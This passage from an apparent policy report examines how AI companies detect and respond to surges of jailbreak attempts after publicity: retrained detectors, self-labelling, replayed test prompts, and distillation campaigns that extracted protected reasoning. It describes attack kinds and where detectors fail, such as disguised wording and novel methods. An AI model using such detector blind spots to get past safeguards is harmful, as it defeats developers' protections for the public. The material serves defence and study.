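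The best defence was a retrained detector that checked each request before it reached the chatbot. After training on one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold. Using the imitations in training lowered the average success rate across both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. Text filters that looked for particular patterns also worked well against similar attacks but much less well against the variants, much as Shen and colleagues' results would suggest.

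In the invented case, 14,000 attempts a day produce 700 harmful outputs without a fix. A 240-fold reduction would leave about 3. If everyone used variants of the original prompt, a 15-fold reduction would leave about 47, slightly fewer than the 50 a day before the report. An update this good could therefore offset a fourteenfold surge made up entirely of variants.

The researchers chose the experiment's attack variants in advance. Real attackers would probably do better, because they can see what the new detector blocks and adjust. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise successful attacks afterwards, and they warned that rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful output can do great damage. In that case the developer should withdraw or restrict the feature first.

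Later work has tried to make the updates automatic. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, first showed that a fixed detector can miss harmful requests when they are disguised. Meta's LlamaGuard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but only 12% to 50% of the same requests in three kinds of disguise. Their own detector looks for requests unlike anything in its training data and updates itself when it finds them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of 2 update steps, compared with 4 for LlamaGuard, although the slowest case took 38. A step is a unit of training, so these figures don't measure how many hours a company would need.

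*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used in its own product since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains the detector. The process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the first result needs correction, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data.

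A sixteen-hour response would be fast enough for Grok, whose surge lasted more than a week, but too slow for Tay, which was online for no more than sixteen hours. The sixteen hours also begin only once staff have noticed the threat. Publicity can help them notice it sooner, because a viral post gives the developer an example immediately and copycats soon supply many more.

The Sangfor system is trained to avoid blocking ordinary users. Half of its training examples are harmless requests, many of them close in style or subject to the harmful ones. In one test, the detector wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests before the updates. Afterwards it blocked fewer than 2% of them and still caught 98% of the harmful ones. The company ran these tests itself. The system handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it would not help with a failure like Sydney's.

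Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, which never reacted to two kinds of misinformation because the wording looked ordinary. This is a serious weakness in any detector that relies on unusual wording, since a request to put somebody in a bikini looks ordinary too. Sangfor has a person confirm each threat, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system misleading examples. Without that check, pranksters could perhaps train the system to block harmless requests by flooding it with ones written in a distinctive style.

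Detectors also now need less computing power and interrupt users less often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a lightweight detector screens all traffic and a stronger one examines whatever looks suspicious. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor. A company facing a surge could make the first detector more sensitive, which would mainly require more computing power, because the second detector decides what to refuse.

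A larger crowd of attackers can still cancel out the benefit of a better detector. At an earlier stage of the same project, testers found about 19 serious weaknesses per million queries in the old system and 9 in a new design, so they would have needed only about twice as many queries to find the same number in the new design. The testers were competing for rewards, so curious newspaper readers would presumably find fewer per query.

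Building a detector quickly still makes it less precise. Anthropic's detector for the Amazon technique was ready in about two weeks, but it raised more false alarms. Making the biology detector more precise took several weeks of rewriting its rules, consulting experts and retraining. The improved detector cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, so most of the questions sent there before had not needed to be.

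### Retraining the model

Retraining the chatbot can lower the success rate of requests that get past the detector, but it usually comes too late for a surge. Posts about jailbreaks on r/ChatGPT peaked in March 2023. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the June version of GPT-3.5 was almost as easy to jailbreak as the March version. The success rate dropped sharply in November, after most of the crowd had lost interest, and the drop seems to have been due to a separate safeguard.

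Retraining can also make the model worse at other things. Yang and colleagues note that it takes a lot of resources and can make a model less creative, which is one reason companies prefer separate detectors. Retraining is still worth doing to defend against people who keep looking for new wordings after a surge.

### Published response plans

Microsoft and X announced their limits only when they introduced them. Anthropic has published part of a plan in advance. Its draft scale grades jailbreaks by how easy they are to discover and weaponize, how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, and how many kinds of attack they make possible. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak being used to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start introducing temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak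 reports around the clock.

Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. The policy burdens every customer, including those who never see a refusal, and the company acknowledged that it hurt customer relations.

The plan is a draft for cybersecurity jailbreaks and would work badly for a surge like Grok's. None of its criteria is based on how many people are attempting the misuse. Undressing people in photos would score low on how much it adds to existing tools, because other websites already offered it, even though the ease of doing it on X made the abuse so widespread. A plan for surges would also need a trigger based on the number of attempts or harmful outputs.

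Sangfor's rules are narrower but more specific. Sangfor puts an updated detector into use only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score counts both missed attacks and false alarms. After two failures, a person takes over. The company can also revert a bad update, which matters when people are working in a hurry.

Anthropic's outline gives no deadlines in hours and does not say when a temporary measure should end. Microsoft began loosening Bing's caps within days, while X kept its paywall even after banning the edits that had caused the outcry. Companies could set a review date when they introduce a limit, so that it doesn't become permanent by default.

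## Monitoring traffic after the incident

Once an emergency limit is in place, the company has to work out whether the attacks still succeed and when it can remove the limit. The number of harmful outputs is a poor guide. Suppose that number falls from 700 a day to 70. A fix may have cut the success rate from 5% to 0.5% while 14,000 attempts a day continue, or nine in ten attackers may have lost interest while the success rate stayed at 5%. In the second case, another viral post could push the number back up to 700 a day.

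### What to count

The company needs to count attempted and successful attacks separately. Attempts should include requests that a detector blocked before they reached the model. Otherwise, a stricter detector will make it look as if the attackers have left.

Knowing how many people are attempting the attack also helps, because a cap per user works only against persistent individuals. Companies can count accounts or internet addresses, but neither is an exact count of people. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used addresses to identify users in the WildChat logs. They set aside 3,099 addresses, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, as probable shared networks, and still warned that their results for individual users were imprecise.

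Analysts should sort the attempts into exact copies of the published prompt, close variants, and new methods. A text search finds the copies if it ignores the question each user added to the prompt. Finding the variants requires a similarity measure or a detector trained on the method. If copies fall while variants rise, users have probably noticed that the company blocked the original wording. The number of new methods matters more than how often each is used, because a thousand people using the same method reveal only one weakness.

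A burst of similar prompts isn't always an attack. Hicke and Tomlinson traced huge spikes late in the WildChat data to prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation, apparently from people running software through the free service. Someone has to read a few of the prompts before counting a spike as a surge in attacks.

### Replaying the same test prompts

The company can distinguish a working fix from fading interest by sending the model the same test prompts every day. The set might contain a few hundred prompts: the published one, rewordings that worked, and some attacks of other kinds. Public interest can't affect the result because the company decides what to send and how often. If the success rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the fix is working, at least on these prompts. If it stays at 5% while harmful outputs in real traffic fall, the attackers have lost interest or become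 less skilled.

If the success rate of attacks falls on the test but not in live traffic, attackers have probably moved to methods that the test doesn't contain. The company should add a second test set with the new methods and keep running the old one.

The test prompts should go through the same product, detector and hidden instructions as a customer's requests, and each should run several times because answers vary. The set also needs harmless prompts that resemble the attack, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The engineers working on the fix shouldn't see all the prompts, or they may produce a fix that works only on the test.

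A few hundred runs can't show that a weakness is gone. If an attack fails in all 300 independent runs, its true success rate could still be about 1%, because an attack with that rate would fail in all 300 about 5% of the time. At 14,000 attempts a day, a 1% success rate would produce about 140 harmful outputs daily. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs.

### A detector during a surge

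The company relies on its detector to count attempts in live traffic, and a surge in attempts changes the share of alerts that are correct. A hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, including 1,000 attempts. Its detector catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests. Attempts then rise fourteenfold, as the number of images Grok posted did, while ordinary use stays the same.

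| Invented case | Normal day | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| Attempts caught | 900 | 12,600 |
| Attempts missed | 100 | 1,400 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Alerts to review | 1,899 | 13,599 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 93% |

If A is the number of attempts, B the number of ordinary requests, s the share of attempts the detector catches and f the share of ordinary requests it wrongly flags, then

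share of alerts that are correct = sA / (sA + fB)

The share rises from 47% to 93% only because A has grown. The detector now misses 1,400 attempts a day instead of 100, and the reviewers have about seven times as much work, but a manager who looked at the share might conclude that the detector had improved.

Alerts also understate the surge. They rose sevenfold while attempts rose fourteenfold, because about half the alerts on a normal day were false alarms, which did not increase. The company can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms and dividing by the share caught:

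A = (alerts − fB) / s = (13,599 − 999) / 0.9 = 14,000

This works only if s and f are the same as before, and publicity can change both. New wording may lower s. Harmless questions may raise f, because people who have read about a jailbreak may ask the chatbot what it is, or paste in the prompt and ask why it worked. A pasted jailbreak is similar to the "gray zone" prompts that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes, such as requests to translate a text or modify code, which can be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

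Suppose a news story leads to 50,000 harmless questions a day, the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, and the number of attempted attacks stays the same. The service would get 2,500 more false alarms a day, for a total of 4,399 alerts. That is 2.3 times the normal number, and only 20% of the alerts would be correct. To the company, this would look like a surge in attacks, even though all the additional alerts came from harmless questions.

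Reviewers can estimate the share of alerts that are correct to within about five percentage points by reading a random sample of 400. Missed attempts are harder to find, because during the surge reviewers would have to read about 700 unflagged requests, on average, to find one. Starting with unflagged requests that received a harmful reply would be quicker but would overlook failed attempts.

### Keeping the detector up to date

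A detector that catches 90% of jailbreak attempts today will probably catch fewer in a few months, because attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured this decline and tested ways to prevent it. Its dataset covers ten months, from February to December 2023, and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests.

The harmless requests came from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' forum collection, which the researchers relabelled by hand. The other 3,000 jailbreaks were simulated. The researchers took 76 prompts from archived copies of the website JailbreakChat and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the simulated users were novices, who were more likely to pick prompts with more net votes, and the rest were experienced users, who preferred the prompts gaining votes fastest. The researchers then attached a different harmful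 question to each jailbreak.

The votes changed which prompts appeared, but the number of prompts stayed at ten a day. The researchers also used the day each prompt's votes peaked as its arrival date and ignored earlier votes, so the data leave out its rise in popularity. The dataset is useful for studying how methods change, but it doesn't measure the size or speed of real surges. Jailbreaks also make up about one request in six, far more than most companies would expect.

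The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The researchers then tried retraining it every week on its own labels. The current detector labeled each new request as a jailbreak or harmless. They added these requests to the training data as if every label were correct and trained a new detector on the enlarged set.

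With both detectors set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the unchanged one missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. At those rates, the unchanged detector would miss 588 jailbreaks in a surge of 14,000 attempts, and the retrained one would miss 42. Retraining with correct labels for every request did no better, so human labelling after the first month would have added nothing in this test.

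The method needed a good initial detector and frequent retraining. When the first detector had only one week of labelled data, weekly retraining caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false alarm rate. Monthly retraining caught 95.6%, almost the same as the 95.5% caught without retraining. Retraining only on the requests with the least certain classifications, to save money, also removed the benefit.

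Self-labelling worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to label nearly all of each week's prompts correctly. The researchers warn that it fails when a completely new kind of attack appears. When they tried two automated attack methods that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful replies.

A sudden surge of attacks could make this weakness worse. Suppose a report reveals a new method, 13,000 people try it, and the detector recognises 10% of the attempts. The next training set then contains 1,300 examples labelled as attacks and 11,700 labelled as harmless, so the new detector might learn to let the method through. The researchers did not test this. If the attacks in the surge copied a familiar jailbreak instead, the labels would mostly be right and retraining should be safe.

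Weekly updates would also be slow for a surge like Grok's. When the number or type of requests changes abruptly, a sensible precaution is to pause automatic self-labelling until people have labelled a sample of the new prompts.

The researchers propose "active monitoring" to detect new methods by a prompt's effect rather than its wording. It starts with requests that drew a harmful reply. A language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful question, and the system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It counts kinds of harm because a model may ignore the new questions and keep answering the original one.

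Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful replies. On the two unfamiliar attack methods, it caught 51% and 79%, far more than the retrained detector did. But it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, which would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day in the hypothetical service. The researchers therefore suggest using it to alert analysts to possible new threats rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

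The detector would have been little use against Grok's image edits, because a plain request to undress somebody contains no separate jailbreak to test with other questions. The researchers also left out attacks that take several messages and assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so the study doesn't cover failures like Sydney's or users who keep rewording a prompt until it works.

### Testing whether the report caused the surge

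A company with good counts of attempted attacks can test whether a news report increased them. It can compare the weeks before and after publication, but attempts might have risen anyway. To account for this, it can also check whether attacks rose as much on similar models that the report did not name, and whether attacks unrelated to the published method rose as much.

Suppose a report describes a method that works on model A. The same company also offers model B, which the report doesn't mention.

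| Invented daily attempts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, matching the report | 100 | 1,200 | ×12 |
| Model A, unrelated attacks | 1,000 | 1,500 | ×1.5 |
| Model B, matching the report | 50 | 100 | ×2 |
| Model B, unrelated attacks | 500 | 500 | ×1 |

Unrelated attacks on model A grew by half, perhaps because the model had just become more popular. Matching attacks doubled on model B, perhaps because the method was already spreading on forums. If both influences also applied to matching attacks on model A, those attacks would have risen from 100 a day to 100 × 1.5 × 2 = 300 without the report. The actual number was 1,200, so the report multiplied attempts by four and added 900 a day.

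That estimate is too low if the report also caused some of the changes in the comparison groups. Readers may have tried the method on model B, as The Autopian's reporter did with a second car dealer's chatbot. If the report caused all of model B's increase, the expected number for model A falls to 150 and the report multiplied attempts by eight. The story may also have led people to attack model A in other ways, which would make even eight too low. The company can check whether readersVtried the method on model B by looking at when matching attempts there began to rise. A jump within hours of publication would suggest that they did, unlike a steady rise that began the week before.

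The main assumption is that, without the report, matching attacks on the two models would have differed only by the general change in attacks on each. Nobody can verify this directly, but the company can check whether it held in earlier weeks and repeat the calculation for dates when no report appeared. If 50 such dates produce apparent effects between 0.7 and 1.5, a factor of four is unlikely to be ordinary variation. If several of them produce factors of three or four, the result is little evidence that the report increased attacks.

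Reverse causation can still distort the comparison, and so can a fix or product launch around the time of publication. The first few hours after publication may therefore be more informative than the first week, particularly if the company releases its fix the next day.

The company must also measure every period in the same way. It should run one fixed version of the detector over stored requests from before and after the report, rather than compare old alerts with new ones. It needs the text of each request, the time to within an hour, the model and product, and whether the system answered, refused or blocked it. Anthropic, for example, keeps requests to Fable 5 for 30 days. A company with that retention period that began its study three weeks after a report would have only nine days of earlier traffic, so it should save a sample as soon as the story appears.

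Account creation dates can also help show whether a change in traffic comes from new or existing users. In a sample of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals changed their habits very little over six months. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The study covered ordinary tasks, so attackers may be less predictable. Still, a company should look separately at accounts that existed before the public report. If those accounts start using the published method, new customers can't explain the change.

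### Copycats and organised campaigns

Even a large, sudden rise in one kind of attack may be unrelated to publicity. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed an attempt to copy its models by distillation, training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators got its models to reveal "protected reasoning", the internal record of how a model works through a task.

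Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it saw 16,000 prompts matching the pattern from 4,000 users. By July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI only in August, after the campaign had ended, so their report can't have inspired it. From these figures alone, though, the campaign could be mistaken for a jailbreak spreading by word of mouth. It started small and grew for weeks, and its 4,000 users averaged four prompts each, about the same as the people who tried DAN in the WildChat logs.

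OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but it published no technical evidence and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) wrote that more than 15,000 users had attempted the attack, but one operator can run thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single reseller network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

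Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. That averages nearly 700 per account, far more than a curious reader would make. In one campaign, accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. A joint advisory on such campaigns from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. It also recommends comparing activity across companies, because the operators spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection.

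Copycats should look different from organised attackers. Many will have old accounts with no payment details in common, and they will tend to try the published wording a few times soon after seeing it, then stop. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because organised attackers can also react to news quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Separate payment details don't rule out coordination either, because a crowd from a forum like 4chan can act together without sharing a credit card.

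An organised group may adopt a method because it read a public report describing it. The report then caused the attempts, but ten thousand accounts controlled by one operator are evidence of only one reader. The company should calculate the before-and-after effect both with and without any suspected campaign. If the effect disappears when the campaign is excluded, the report may have interested one organisation and hardly anyone else.

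The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. During a surge, the monitoring might then count a deliberately useless answer as a successful attack. Users wrongly flagged as distillers would also get worse answers without knowing it. A company that alters answers should at least record which ones it changed.

### When to lift emergency limits

When a company introduces a limit, it should also decide what would justify lifting it. The main condition should be that the fix could withstand attackers returning in the same numbers. Suppose the company would accept 50 minor harmful outputs a day and has seen 14,000 attempts a day at the peak. The success rate then has to be below 50/14,000, or about 0.36%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 840 test runs without a success, and the tests would have to resemble what attackers send. No daily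 allowance makes sense for failures that could help somebody kill people, and in those cases the limit should stay until the company has blocked the method and the variants it can find.

The tests must run with the emergency limit switched off, in a copy of the system that the public can't use. A cap on conversation length, for example, can hide that the model still fails in long conversations.

A drop in attempts is a weaker reason to lift a limit because the limit itself may be causing the drop. People stop trying a feature they can't use, and some will come back when they hear that it works again. If the fix fails the test but the harm is minor and the limit seriously inconveniences ordinary users, the company might still decide to lift the limit once interest has faded, though it should expect to need it again.

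Before lifting any restrictions, the company should also review its backlog of alerts and check whether a sample of recent requests contains new attack methods. The unread alerts could include a variation of the attack that defeats the fix. If reviewers find a new method that works, the company should add it to the test and run the test again.

The company can then remove the limit for a random 5% of accounts and compare their rate of harmful outputs with everyone else's. If the hypothetical service's million daily requests are spread evenly across accounts, the 5% would make about 50,000 a day, enough to reveal a serious problem within a few days but probably not a rare one. If the company selects only accounts that existed before the announcement, attackers can't get into the group by opening new accounts. If the two rates stay close, the company can extend access in steps, as Microsoft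 did when it raised Bing's caps.

The company should keep running the test prompts after it lifts the limit, since a later model update may reopen the weakness. It also needs a trigger for restoring the limit. This should be an estimated number of successful attacks, because a rise in alerts may only mean that the announcement made the news and people are asking about it.
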